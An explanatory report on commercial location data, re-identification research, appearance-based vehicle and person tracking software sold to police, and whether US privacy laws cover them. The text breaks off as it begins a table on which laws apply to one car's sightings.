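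According to a DRN contract that Vice obtained, more than 600 businesses were collecting scans, and DRN had more than 9 billion of them. A lookup cost $20. For $70, a customer could get a "live alert", an email with the car's location when a camera next saw it. The contract mentioned over 1,000 customer accounts, each of which several people could share. If DRN suspected a customer of using the data for personal reasons, it would give the customer 30 days to fix the problem before taking action.

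DRN now processes over 500 million scans a month, according to a company profile on Populer. That is about a fortieth of Flock's reported volume. It averages fewer than two scans a month for each of the roughly 290 million vehicles registered in the United States, so a DRN search will miss most of a typical driver's trips. But repossession agents photograph parked cars, often outside homes, and the records go back years. The database is therefore probably better at showing where someone lives or stays than which routes they drive.

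Insurers, lenders and private investigators buy DRN's data, and police can search it too. A competitor, MVTrac, told ABC7 in *Hidden surveillance powered by repo industry* that it supplies cameras to repossession agents, tow-truck operators, apartment complexes and airports. MVTrac had more than a billion records, and some of its photographs showed people.

### What phones, cars and tyres report

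A weather or shopping app that has permission to use a phone's location can pass the coordinates to other companies. Data brokers, which collect and resell personal information, pay some developers to include the brokers' code in their apps. The auctions that decide which advertisement to show can also reveal where the phone is. Brokers link these points through an advertising identifier, a code that many apps on the same phone can read, to trace the phone's movements indoors as well as on the road.

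Phone companies have also sold location data. According to Techdirt's *location data* archive, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in June 2026 for the Federal Communications Commission, which had fined AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations.

A connected car has a satellite receiver and its own mobile connection, and it can send its position, speed and braking to the manufacturer. General Motors (GM) recorded some drivers' locations every few seconds, according to CarPro. Recording a location every three seconds would produce 1,200 points in an hour of driving, compared with two or three plate matches a day for each plaintiff in Norfolk. The car's record also shows where each trip began and ended.

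A car's tyres can also reveal its movements. Many countries require tyre pressure sensors, which report to the car's computer by radio. Each sensor broadcasts a fixed, unencrypted identification number, so a nearby receiver can recognise the same car later. *Can’t Hide Your Stride* (Lizarribar, Scalingi, Giustiniano and co-authors, 2026) tested this with receivers that cost about $100 each. In ten weeks they collected more than six million messages from over 20,000 cars, according to IMDEA Networks' *Your car’s tire sensors could be used to track you* (2026). The receivers worked from more than 50 metres away and did not need a clear view of the car. The researchers inferred movement patterns for only 12 vehicles, according to beSpacific's *Vehicle Tire Pressure Sensors Enable Silent Tracking* (2026). The experiment is good evidence that such tracking would be cheap, but not that police or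 brokers do it.

| Source | When it records a location | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Police plate readers | The car passes a camera | Travel between cameras |
| Repossession databases | A camera vehicle passes the car, often while it is parked | Most trips |
| Phone location data | An app or the phone network logs the phone | Phones that are off or share no location |
| Connected cars | The car reports its position | Older cars and drivers who have switched reporting off |
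| Tyre sensors | The car passes a hidden receiver | Anywhere without a receiver |

### Why a trail without a name still identifies someone

Sellers often call location data anonymous because they have removed the names. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) tested how much protection that gives. The researchers used 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people, which gave each person's location to the nearest hour and phone antenna. They picked a few points at random from one person's trail and checked whether anyone else's trail contained all of them. Four points were enough to single out 95 percent of people.

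This is because people's combinations of places are unusual even when each place is busy. Thousands of people may be near a certain office at nine on Monday morning. Far fewer of them are also near a particular dentist on Tuesday afternoon, and perhaps only one then spends Saturday evening in a certain suburb. Making the times and places less precise reduced the share of unique trails only slowly.

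Critics replied that 1.5 million people is a small sample, and that more people would match the same four points in a larger one. One of them, Khaled El Emam, estimated that only about 1 percent of people would be unique in a dataset of some 20 million. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021), Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye checked his method against real records. With two known points, 86 percent of people were unique in a sample of 200,000. His method predicted that this would fall to 30 percent among a million people, but the actual figure was about 70 percent. The prediction was wrong because the method assumed that everyone who was not unique matched exactly one other person in the data.

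Farzanehfar and his co-authors used a statistical model to estimate that four points would single out 93 percent of people in a dataset of 60 million. They also calculated a minimum that does not depend on the model, which was only 22 percent for four points and 87 percent for five. The true share in a whole country is therefore much less certain than the 95 percent measured in 2013, but even 22 percent of 60 million is about 13 million people.

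Plate reads have the same weakness. Gao, Sun and Cai (2019), in *Quantifying privacy vulnerability of individual mobility traces*, studied a month of reads of 14 million vehicles in Guangzhou, China. Five reads singled out about 90 percent of the vehicles, even when times were accurate only to half a day. The data averaged fewer than 19 reads per vehicle, a quarter of what Norfolk's cameras would record of each plaintiff in a month. Replacing plates with random codes would therefore protect few drivers. Results vary by place, though. In phone records from Shenzhen, four points singled out nearly 75 percent of people, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*.

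Even after a trail has been singled out, naming the person who left it requires knowing a few places where that person has been. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018), a survey of the research, describes a test of seven methods for naming people from such data, in which the best identified only about 20 percent. But police investigating one person have an easier task. If they know the suspect's address, they can look for the phone that is there each night. If they have only the trail, they can look up who lives where it stops each night.

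Some companies sell or publish only totals, such as the number of phones in each area every half hour. These are safer, but they can still leak information about individuals. *Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (2017) describes how to rebuild individual trails from totals by assuming that people stay put at night, keep moving in roughly the same direction by day and repeat their routines. It reports accuracy of up to 91 percent. D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, rebuilt the method and tested it on public data from Beijing and Porto. They confirmed that totals leak information but thought the original accuracy figures were probably too high. The method also needs complete totals for the same group of people throughout, which many published statistics would not provide.

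Removing real coordinates and dates from location data does little to protect people either. A public dataset of 100,000 people's movements in Japan gave positions on an unlabelled grid and numbered the days from 0 to 74. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025) rotated and flipped the grid until its crowded areas matched a population map of Nagoya. To find the dates, they used four Monday holidays and one Tuesday when people had stayed off work. This pattern fitted only the autumn of 2019, when Japan had a public holiday for the emperor's enthronement. The quietest day in the data was the day of a typhoon. When the researchers added enough noise to protect people, the data lost much of its value for research.

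### What regulators and states have done

Until 2024, GM encouraged car buyers to join a program called Smart Driver, according to Fortune (2025). The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that GM and its subsidiary OnStar used a misleading sign-up process and sold precise location and driving data from millions of vehicles without drivers' consent. Insurers could use the data to set prices. GM settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

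The FTC finalized its order on January 14, 2026, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. For five years, GM may not give location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies, the companies that compile files on people for insurers and lenders. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' express consent before collecting, using or sharing the data, with exceptions such as helping emergency services. GM must let drivers request a copy of their data, ask for its deletion and, if the car allows it, switch off precise location tracking.

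The order binds only GM, and it still lets the company build up location records of drivers who agree. Once the five-year ban ends in January 2031, GM may sell data to consumer reporting agencies again if drivers consent. The FTC told commenters on the settlement that, even during the ban, drivers can send their data directly to an insurer in return for a discount.

The FTC has also acted against brokers of phone location data. In 2024 it barred X-Mode Social and its successor, Outlogic, from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics and places of worship. In January 2025 it finalised a similar order against Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which sold location data to government agencies. These orders also last 20 years. They still allow the sale of data about most ordinary travel, and the Gravy order makes exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

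Some states have gone further. In 2025 Montana became the first to stop its own agencies from buying location data that they would otherwise need a court's permission to get. Maryland and Oregon have banned companies from selling people's precise location, which also keeps it from private buyers. Texas sued GM in 2024 for selling driving data. A Rhode Island bill against warrantless purchases died in committee, according to the ACLU of Rhode Island's *The Fourth Amendment is Not For Sale Act* (2026).

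Free speech protections also make it harder for states to restrict private plate readers, because they generally cover taking photographs in public. Vice reported that when Arkansas banned private plate collection, DRN argued that the ban violated the First Amendment. DRN also sued Utah over a similar law and dropped the case after the state amended the law.

### Why buying differs from demanding

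The Fourth Amendment limits what the government may do, not what companies may collect. A judge can ask whether police needed a warrant to compel a company to hand over records, but if the company sells them willingly, police can say that they forced nobody and bought only what other customers can buy.

The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law from 1986, leaves a similar gap. It limits when phone and internet companies can give customer data to police without legal process, but it covers only certain kinds of company (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2026), and data brokers are usually not among them. An app can therefore sell location data to a broker, which can then sell it to the police.

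In *Chatrie*, police obtained two hours of phone location data from Google. The Court did not decide whether buying such data is a search. According to Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, Justice Kagan wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand the information", so government lawyers can argue that buying data is not demanding it. But in the same passage she wrote that police conducted a search when they "gained access" to the records, which they also do when they buy them. The Court protected the data because of how much it reveals, and it reveals as much when police buy it as when they demand it.

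The government's best reply is that people cannot reasonably expect privacy in something that is openly for sale. This argument is weak for phone data, since few people know which of their apps sell it. It is stronger for plate scans by repossession companies, because anyone can see a parked car and most courts let police search even their own plate records without a warrant. A connected car's location history falls between the two, because it covers travel on public roads but is about as complete as the GPS tracking that worried five justices in *Jones*.

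### Bills in Congress

In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have banned many of these purchases, but the Senate did not pass it. Supporters then put a ban on purchases by federal law enforcement into a larger bill, the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The Senate version went to the Judiciary Committee, with no vote scheduled, according to Modern Action's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*.

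Supporters also tried to ban federal data purchases through the renewal of Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications and that was due to expire in April 2026. Representative Warren Davidson proposed an amendment to do this, but the main proposal in late April had no warrant requirement, according to Tech Policy Press. In August, civil liberties groups were still urging the Senate to act (EPIC, *Close the Commercial Data Broker Loophole*, 2026). *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) reports that federal agencies were still buying data in November.

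Davidson argues that agencies already need a warrant to get a person's location from a phone company, so they should not be able to avoid it by paying a broker (Office of Rep. Davidson). Supporters also complain of secrecy. The Brennan Center (2026) reports that a working group for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, warned that nobody in those agencies knew exactly what they had bought. ODNI published its first report on such purchases in September 2026, but Sherman notes that federal police agencies have nothing comparable.

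The Biden administration opposed the 2024 bill because foreign governments and private companies could have kept buying data that American agencies could not. That is a good reason to restrict sales to every buyer rather than exempt the police. Investigators would also have lost leads in cases where they did not yet have enough evidence for a warrant. This is a real drawback, but it applies to any warrant requirement.

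A federal ban on buying data might not cover plate databases. If it applied only to data that police would otherwise need a warrant to get, plate reads would fall outside it under most courts' rulings. *Closing the Data Broker Loophole*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog group POGO, proposes a wider ban that includes anything police would need a subpoena to get. That could cover DRN's records, which the company can refuse to hand over without a subpoena. But the ban in the 2026 bill applies to federal law enforcement, so city police could still buy the data.

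### A city that removes its cameras

Suppose a city with a network like Norfolk's votes to remove all 176 cameras, and a detective later wants to know where a resident has been driving. Under Virginia's 21-day limit, the old system would have returned about 50 reads of a frequently recorded car, but the city now has no reads to search.

For $20, the price in DRN's contract, the detective could search the repossession database instead. It might contain only one or two sightings of the car from the past month, but it could also show where the car was parked on nights several years ago, which the city's cameras could not. If a broker sells location data from the resident's phone, the detective could learn far more. A car that reports its position every three seconds and runs for an hour a day would produce about 36,000 location points in a month.

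If the city kept its cameras but deleted reads after seven days, the detective could likewise buy older reads from a seller. Even where the time limit also covers purchased reads, as in Connecticut, the seller would still have them, and the detective could buy them again.

Removing the cameras would still make casual, routine searches of many drivers harder, but it would do less to stop a determined search for one driver. San Jose's police ran 261,711 searches, which would have cost more than $5 million at $20 each, though a police subscription might be much cheaper. Officers would also lose most immediate alerts about stolen cars, because repossession agents pass any given street only occasionally.

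## How can software follow a car or a person without reading a plate?

Software can follow a car without reading its plate by finding pictures from different cameras that seem to show the same car. Researchers call this re-identification, and it also works on people. On some standard tests, the best systems rank the correct vehicle or person first in more than 95 percent of searches. Scores fall sharply when the cameras or vehicle types are unfamiliar, or when people change their clothes. Police can already buy tools that search by appearance.

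### From a picture to a ranked list

Suppose a silver hatchback passes one camera at 8:00, and a detective wants to know whether it later passed a second one. The software first finds every vehicle in the second camera's video and draws a box around it. It then follows each box from frame to frame, so that it counts each passing car only once.

A neural network then converts the picture in each box into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Similar-looking vehicles get similar lists. The length of the list depends on the network's design. *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification* (Hermans, Beyer and Leibe, 2017) uses 128 numbers for each picture, while *FM-ReID* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,608.

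Next, the software measures the distance between the hatchback's embedding and the embedding of each vehicle at the second camera, and ranks those vehicles from nearest to farthest. Researchers call the starting picture the query and the pictures the software searches the gallery. The ranked list always has a first entry, even if the hatchback never reached the second camera, so someone has to look at the top results or set a maximum distance beyond which the software reports no match.

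A system can compute each embedding once, when the vehicle passes, and store it. Later searches then only have to compare lists of numbers. Some older designs instead fed two pictures through the network together to measure how similar they were. Hermans and colleagues considered that this required far too much computation for searching, because the network has to process each query together with every picture in the gallery. Stored embeddings make it practical to search past traffic by appearance, much as stored text makes it practical to search by plate.

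### How a network learns which differences matter

Photos of the front and back of one car can look less alike than photos of the fronts of two cars of the same model. A neural network therefore has to learn to ignore changes in angle and lighting but detect a small dent. Researchers train it on pictures that people have labelled to show which vehicle or person appears in each.

A common training method is the triplet loss, which *FaceNet* (2015) applied to faces. It uses three pictures at a time: an anchor *a*, a second picture *p* of the same car, and a picture *n* of a different car. The formula is:

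L = max(0, m + D(a, p) − D(a, n))

Here D is the distance between two embeddings, m is a chosen margin, and L is a penalty that training is meant to reduce. The penalty is zero only if the different car is farther from the anchor than the same car by at least the margin. Suppose the margin is 0.3, the two pictures of the same car are 0.5 apart, and the different car is 0.6 from the anchor. The penalty is 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.2, so training adjusts the network to bring the first pair closer together and move the different car farther away. If the first pair is still 0.5 apart, the penalty is zero once the different car is 0.8 or more away, and this triplet no longer changes the network.

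Most triplets are too easy to be useful, because a network quickly learns to tell a silver hatchback from a red bus. The number of possible triplets also grows with the cube of the number of pictures. Hermans and colleagues addressed both problems by using small batches, for example four pictures each of 18 people. For each picture, they chose the least similar picture of the same person and the most similar picture of someone else from that batch. Choosing the hardest examples from the whole collection would have worked less well, because many of those are outliers.

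### Travel time and road layout

Software may not be able to tell two silver hatchbacks of the same model apart by appearance alone, but it often can by also using time and place. Suppose two cameras are a kilometre apart. If a similar car appears at the second camera 20 seconds after the hatchback passed the first, the hatchback would have had to travel at 180 km/h to be that car, so the software can discard the match. It can also use the road layout to rule out cars, such as those coming from a street that the hatchback could not have reached. The latest possible arrival time is harder to set, because the driver may have stopped for petrol.

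*CityFlow* (Tang, Naphade and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of combining appearance with time and distance. One method ranked vehicles by appearance, then reordered the list using time and distance. Another first worked out plausible travel times between cameras and compared only the vehicles that fitted them. With the same software for the other steps, the first method scored 40.6 percent and the second 46.3 percent on IDF1, which measures how many vehicle sightings the system assigns to the right vehicle. Newer systems score much higher, but removing impossible candidates early still makes sense.

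A system can also consider how likely the time gap between two pictures would be if they showed the same person. Suppose 30 percent of people who walk from one camera to another take 40 to 60 seconds, but only 2 percent of all pairs of pictures from those cameras are that far apart in time. A gap in that range is then 15 times as common among true matches as among all pairs, which is strong evidence for a match. Without the comparison to all pairs, the method is much weaker because it also favors gaps that are common between pictures of different people.

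In *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking*, Fauzan, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of weighting on pictures of pedestrians. It corrected a wrong first result in 4.2 percent of searches and replaced a correct one with a wrong one in 0.1 percent. However, about two-fifths of the gain in the overall score arose because the correct answer in the test never comes from the same camera as the query, so a system can improve its score just by marking down every picture from that camera. The rest of the gain was larger for weaker image software, which left more mistakes to correct.

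### Rank-1 accuracy and mean average precision

Researchers usually report two scores. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the first picture in the list shows the right vehicle or person. Mean average precision, or mAP, also depends on where the other correct pictures appear. For a query with M correct pictures in the gallery, the average precision is:

AP = (1/M) × the sum of P(i) over every rank i that holds a correct picture

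The precision P(i) is the share of the first i pictures that are correct. If two pictures are correct, at ranks 1 and 4, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, so the average precision is 0.75. If the second were at rank 40 instead, the average precision would fall to about 0.53, while rank-1 accuracy would stay the same. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all queries.

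Both scores apply only when the gallery contains the right vehicle. They don't measure how often the software would pick out a stranger's car if the hatchback had taken another road, a common situation for police.

### The standard tests and the best scores

Researchers compare systems on shared collections of labelled pictures. The most widely used one for vehicles, VeRi-776, covers one hour of one afternoon, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep-Learning-based Vehicle Re-Identification* (2024) criticises it as too narrow to test every difficulty of the task. VehicleID has far more vehicles but shows them mainly from the front and back, according to *Mixture of Enhanced-View Experts for Multi-Query Vehicle ReID and A Large-Scale Benchmark* (2026). CityFlow provides video, so it can also test whether a system follows vehicles from camera to camera. Its creators blacked out the plates and faces.

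For people, the usual test collection is Market-1501. Other collections show the same person in different outfits, and *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) describes the main ones.

| Test | Size | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| VeRi-776 | 776 vehicles, about 49,000 pictures | 20 cameras in one square kilometre, 4 to 5 p.m. |
| VehicleID | 26,267 vehicles, 221,763 pictures | Mainly front and rear views |
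| CityFlow | 666 vehicles, 3.25 hours of video | 40 cameras at 10 junctions, up to 2.5 km apart |
| Market-1501 | 1,501 people, 32,668 pictures | 6 cameras |
| PRCC | 221 people, 33,698 pictures | 3 cameras, two outfits each |
| LTCC | 152 people, 17,119 pictures | At least two cameras and 2 to 14 outfits each |

These networks are small compared with commercial ones. A later version of the CityFlow collection covers 46 cameras and 880 vehicles, according to *A Robust Deep Networks based Multi-Object MultiCamera Tracking System* (2025). MuRI, the largest vehicle collection that *Mixture of Enhanced-View Experts* describes, covers 6,142 cameras. Flock's commercial network has about 120,000 cameras.

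In September 2026 Li and colleagues reported 98.3 percent rank-1 accuracy and 87.8 percent mAP on VeRi-776, ahead of the other methods they listed. Their system reached 87.4 percent rank-1 accuracy on VehicleID, and 96.1 percent rank-1 accuracy and 92.3 percent mAP on Market-1501. *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports slightly higher Market-1501 scores of 96.5 and 92.5 percent. Some of these tests leave little room for improvement, and *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) had already described the person tests as almost saturated, while warning that the same models struggle in new surroundings.

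*Refer-CityFlow and M3Track* (Nguyen, Vo and colleagues, 2026) reports the best CityFlow result among these recent works, an IDF1 score of 86.8 percent for following vehicles across cameras. But the test covered only four of CityFlow's 40 cameras, and the method relies on cameras whose views partly overlap, so that two of them film a car at the same moment. Most plate readers stand much farther apart, so the result is weak evidence that software could follow a car through long stretches of road that have no cameras.

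### New cameras and unfamiliar vehicles

Ben Mabrouk, Tadros and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Generalization Limits in Vehicle Re-Identification* that the high vehicle scores came partly from memorisation. For at least 90 percent of the vehicles in two standard tests, the training pictures included other vehicles of the same type, colour and model. A network could therefore do well by learning the details of those models, without learning to tell vehicles apart in general.

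The researchers first tested three leading methods on a different camera network. The methods scored 80 to 84 percent mean average precision when trained and tested on VeRi-776, but 63 to 64 percent when trained on pictures from another collection, VeRI-Wild, and tested on VeRi-776. Some of that drop may have occurred because the researchers had to leave out camera and viewpoint information that the methods normally use.

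In the second experiment, the researchers kept the same cameras but trained the methods on sedans, SUVs, vans and similar cars, then tested them on hatchbacks, pickups, buses and trucks.

| Vehicles in the VeRi-776 test | Familiar types, mAP | Unfamiliar types, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Front and rear views mixed | 90–91 percent | 57–60 percent |
| Front compared with front | 93–95 percent | 67–69 percent |
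| Front compared with rear | 89–92 percent | 45–47 percent |

A company with cameras in thousands of towns could avoid much of this loss by training on its own pictures, which would include many pickups. The experiment is more worrying for a small supplier or for a police department that buys software trained in another country.

Matching a front view to a rear view is harder. Two cars of the same model and colour may differ only in a scratch or a sticker, and a sticker on the rear window does not help if the search image shows the front. Ben Mabrouk and colleagues give the example of a truck photographed from the front, where the image does not show whether it is carrying the cargo that another camera recorded from behind. They do not report separate scores for pairs of the same model, so their results do not show how often software confuses two such cars. The error rate for those pairs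 is probably well above the average.

People are still much better than general-purpose AI models at matching the front of a vehicle to its rear. *Front-to-Back* (Mots'oehli and Babeli, 2026) tested this with 500 cases collected on South African roads. The task was to match a vehicle ahead of a moving car with the same vehicle seen behind it later, after a gap with no pictures, and each case had at least three candidates. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 76.6 percent of the time when given a close-up of the vehicle, while 25 volunteers averaged 92.2 percent on the same pictures. Random guessing would have been right 17.8 percent of the time, and matching by colour alone 47.6 percent.

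Most models did worse when shown the whole scene instead of a close-up, while people did slightly better. The researchers ran the models in June and July 2026 without special training for the task, so newer or specialised ones may do better. But picking from a handful of vehicles is much easier than picking from hundreds.

### Night and changes of clothes

VeRi-776 can't show how well software works at night because its cameras recorded only in the late afternoon. Xu, Liu and Dai (2026) explain in *Bridging Day and Night* that glare and the grainy noise of low light can drastically change a vehicle's appearance in night pictures. Their method learns to match day and night pictures without labels, and they report rank-1 accuracy close to that of the best methods trained with labels. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Anytime Retrieval* that no existing test for recognising people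 covered day and night as well as short and long periods, so they built one that does.

A change of clothes is among the hardest problems for software that recognizes people by appearance. Clothing takes up most of a picture of a person, so a network trained on ordinary tests learns to rely on it. When the clothes change, the network has to use subtler clues such as body shape. The method in *Thinking Before Matching* scored 92.5 percent mean average precision (mAP) on Market-1501 but 46.2 percent on PRCC, where people change outfits. The two tests use different people and cameras, so clothing may not explain the whole difference. A partial version of another method, *QA-ReID* (2026), reached 55.3 percent on PRCC but only 18.2 percent on LTCC, which has more outfits.

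In *MINER*, Nir, Strugo and Shamir (2026) say the problem is still unsolved. They improved several existing systems by training them on the hardest combinations: two people who look alike, and one person in two very different outfits.

People are harder than cars to follow by appearance over long periods because they change their clothes. Someone in a red coat may be easy to trace across a city centre for an afternoon but almost impossible to find the next day in different clothes. A car with a dented door and a roof rack can look the same for months.

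### Searching by written description

Re-identification needs a picture to start from, but a detective may have only a witness's description of a green van with a ladder on top. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, can search using that description alone.

CLIP, a widely used example, places pictures and text in the same embedding space. Training moves each picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. To search, the software converts a description such as "green van with a ladder" into an embedding and finds the pictures whose embeddings are nearest. This is more flexible than a menu of makes and colours because users can search for features that nobody listed in advance.

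A written description such as "green van with a ladder" can fit many vans, and the search ranks them by how well they match. Re-identification, which searches by picture, tries to find one particular van using details that no witness mentioned. General image models are often poor at re-identification because, as Mots'oehli and Babeli point out, they learn to group similar things together and so may not distinguish two white sedans. A detective could use both methods, first finding a likely van by description and then searching with its picture.

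Nguyen and colleagues built a research system that follows vehicles from a written request. A language model turns the request into fields such as colour, vehicle type, camera and time, and asks the user about anything missing. Other software finds matching vehicles, follows them within each camera's view and links them between cameras. On requests written by 50 volunteers, the system's best IDF1 score was 65.4 percent. On requests that specified a location, removing the system's questions to the user cut the score from 69.3 to 51.2 percent.

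Many of the requests behind that 65.4 percent named the cameras where the vehicle would appear, which a detective often wouldn't know. The scoring also checked each camera separately, so the system wasn't penalized for giving the same car different identities at two cameras. The figure therefore doesn't show how well the system can track a vehicle along an unknown route. The system's clearest advantage was speed. On 30 requests, it counted the matching vehicles about as accurately as people did, in 16 minutes instead of 88.

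### Following one car past five cameras

Test scores alone do not show how far to trust a match, because that also depends on how many other cars pass. Suppose 400 cars, including the silver hatchback, pass the next camera during the time when the hatchback could have arrived. For illustration, suppose also that the software recognises the hatchback 90 percent of the time and wrongly matches each of the other cars 0.5 percent of the time.

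On average, the software produces 0.9 correct matches and about 2 wrong ones. About 31 percent of its matches (0.9 ÷ 2.9) are therefore correct, even though it rejects 99.5 percent of the other cars.

If the hatchback has a rare roof rack, and only 20 of the 400 cars could have one like it, the expected number of wrong matches falls to 0.1 and a match is right about 90 percent of the time. Better knowledge of travel times also helps. If it cuts the possible arrival period to a fifth, 80 of the 400 cars remain.

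| Cars to choose from | Wrong matches expected | Chance that a match is right | Chance that five in a row are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 | 31 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 80 | 0.4 | 69 percent | 16 percent |
| 20 | 0.1 | 90 percent | 59 percent |

The last column assumes that the software finds a match at every camera and that errors at different cameras are independent. Even with the roof rack, about two in five of the completed tracks would contain a mistake. After the first mistake, the software may follow the wrong car quite accurately, which would make the track look convincing.

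The 90 percent figure is also probably too high. The 20 remaining cars look more like the hatchback than the other 380 did, so the software would probably mistake them for it more often. If it wrongly matched 5 percent of them instead of 0.5 percent, the chance that a match is right would fall to about 47 percent. And if the hatchback turned onto another road before the next camera, every match there would be wrong.

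An officer who looks at the pictures can remove some of these errors, as the volunteers' results in South Africa suggest. This works better for a short list from one camera than for thousands of matches across a city. A fully automatic record of everyone's movements by appearance would therefore be much less reliable than one based on plates, since two cars rarely have the same plate number.

### What police can buy

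Software that searches for vehicles by their features is an established product. Flock Safety advertises that its Vehicle Fingerprint can produce evidence even when no plate is visible. A poor picture limits what such a search can find. *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios* (2026) includes many pictures in which trees or other vehicles hide too much of a car to identify its make and model, or in which its colour is unclear.

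In February 2025 Flock Safety (2025) added a free-text search called FreeForm. The company presented it as a way to find vehicles with its plate readers and video cameras, and gave "blue SUV with a racing stripe" as an example. The current product page, *Flock FreeForm*, also offers searches for people in video, such as a man in a blue shirt and cowboy hat.

Police use Flock's plate-reader cameras to search for people by description. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of these searches, including "person on skateboard" and "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some mentioned race or signs of political affiliation, and some covered many hundreds of cameras. The ACLU of South Dakota reports that Flock is adding 15-second clips and live video to its plate readers, which would give such searches more footage of passengers and bystanders.

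Veritone, a video analytics company, sells a tool called Track that follows people through video by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories. Track had 400 customers in 2025, including state and local police, according to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans* (2025). The Marshall Project (2025) reported that users cannot search by skin colour. A company representative told StateScoop (2024) that Track does not use facial recognition and relies on features such as height and distinctive clothing. Veritone later extended Track to vehicles, according to Biometric Update's *Veritone Track updated to include AI-assisted vehicle tracking at scale*. Biometric Update's *US police tracking people using AI that identifies non biometric attributes* reports that Justice Department lawyers have used Track in criminal investigations.

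| Capability | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding vehicles by make, colour and other features | On sale |
| Finding vehicles or people from a written description | On sale |
| Following a person through video by clothing and build | On sale |
| Recognising people after a change of clothes | Research, with low scores on hard tests |
| Following a described vehicle automatically across a whole city | Research, tested on four cameras |

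The makers' descriptions show what these products are for, but not how often they are wrong. The academic scores don't show this either, because they come from different software and mostly from clearer tasks. A useful independent test would run each product on cameras it had never used, include searches for cars and people absent from the footage, and count the false matches.

On a plate-reader network, though, police often need only one good match by appearance. In the Virginia lottery-ticket case, a detective searched for a white BMW with black rims and found a photograph that showed its plate. Once officers have the plate, they can search by it, so errors in matching by appearance don't build up from one sighting to the next. Long chains of uncertain matches are mainly a problem when tracking people on foot or using ordinary video cameras, which often can't read plates.

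## Do rules written for plate readers cover tracking by appearance?

Rules written for plate readers cover some tracking by appearance. State plate reader laws usually apply when police search a plate-reader database for a car by its roof rack or stickers. Few of them clearly apply to the same search in ordinary street video, and they rarely cover tracking pedestrians. Fourth Amendment cases allow police to look for a car by its appearance, but they do not settle whether police may use software to link such sightings across a whole city without a warrant. Biometric laws do not cover most of what these rules miss, because they mainly protect faces and fingerprints.

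### What counts as a plate reader

Whether a law covers tracking by appearance depends mostly on how it defines the equipment and data it regulates. California's *Civil Code section 1798.90.5* applies to searchable databases produced by cameras and software that "read and convert images of registration plates". It covers any data "collected through the use of" such a system, so a photograph of a car in the database counts even if mud hid the plate.

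The Washington State Legislature's *Automated License Plate Reader Systems* (2026) also applies only to systems that turn images of plates into data, but it covers all the data those systems collect, including "automobile characteristics". The ACLU is a leading critic of the cameras, but its *Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026) defines a system in nearly the same way, so it too depends on software reading plates.

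Three states, including Virginia and Oregon, also regulate systems that analyse the vehicle itself. The Code of Virginia covers software that converts images of "license plates, vehicles, or a combination of both", and Oregon's *Senate Bill 1516* (2026) covers plates "or other vehicle characteristics". Both laws apply only to "high-speed cameras", a term neither defines.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Democracy and Government Accountability* (2026) covers any recording device "capable", with suitable software, of converting plates or "vehicle descriptors" into data. Legislators added the descriptors during drafting. The General Assembly's earlier bill, *An Act Concerning Automated License Plate Reader Systems* (2026), mentioned only plates when introduced, and the substitute version widened the definition.

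Alabama's rule comes closest to covering only plates. According to the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association, police there must send the state registry the plate, time, place and agency for each read, so a car without a readable plate would not appear in the registry.

| Law | Equipment | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama's state registry | Police plate readers | Plate, time, place and agency |
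| California | Cameras and software that read plates | Anything the system collects |
| Washington | Systems that read plates | Anything the system collects, including car characteristics |
| Virginia | High-speed cameras with software that reads plates or vehicles | Anything the system collects or generates |
| Oregon | High-speed cameras with software that reads plates or vehicle characteristics | Anything the system collects, including video |
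| Connecticut | Any device capable of reading plates or vehicle descriptors | Anything the system captures, stores, processes or derives |

The data definitions also affect whether retention limits cover embeddings, the lists of numbers that software computes from pictures to recognise a car again. If a supplier deleted a picture after 21 days but kept its embedding, Virginia's limit would still apply because the state regulates data that a system generates. Connecticut's would also apply because it regulates data derived from a system.

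The rules in Washington and Oregon refer only to data that a system collects. A supplier could argue that they don't cover an embedding, because it is computed from a picture rather than collected. That argument is weak, since keeping the embedding would defeat the purpose of deleting the picture. Legislators could rule it out by adding a word or two, as the ACLU does by including anything "derived, or inferred".

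### One car and its driver, seen four times

Suppose a plate reader records a grey estate car at 9:00. The driver then covers the plate. At 9:20 another plate reader photographs the car, and a detective finds the picture by searching for the car's roof rack. At 9:35 an ordinary traffic camera films the car, and software picks it out by appearance. The driver parks and walks away, and software uses his green jacket to follow him across the city's street cameras.

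The table shows which rules apply to each sighting. "All four" means the law limits how long police may keep the record, what they may use it for and whom they may share it with, and requires audits.

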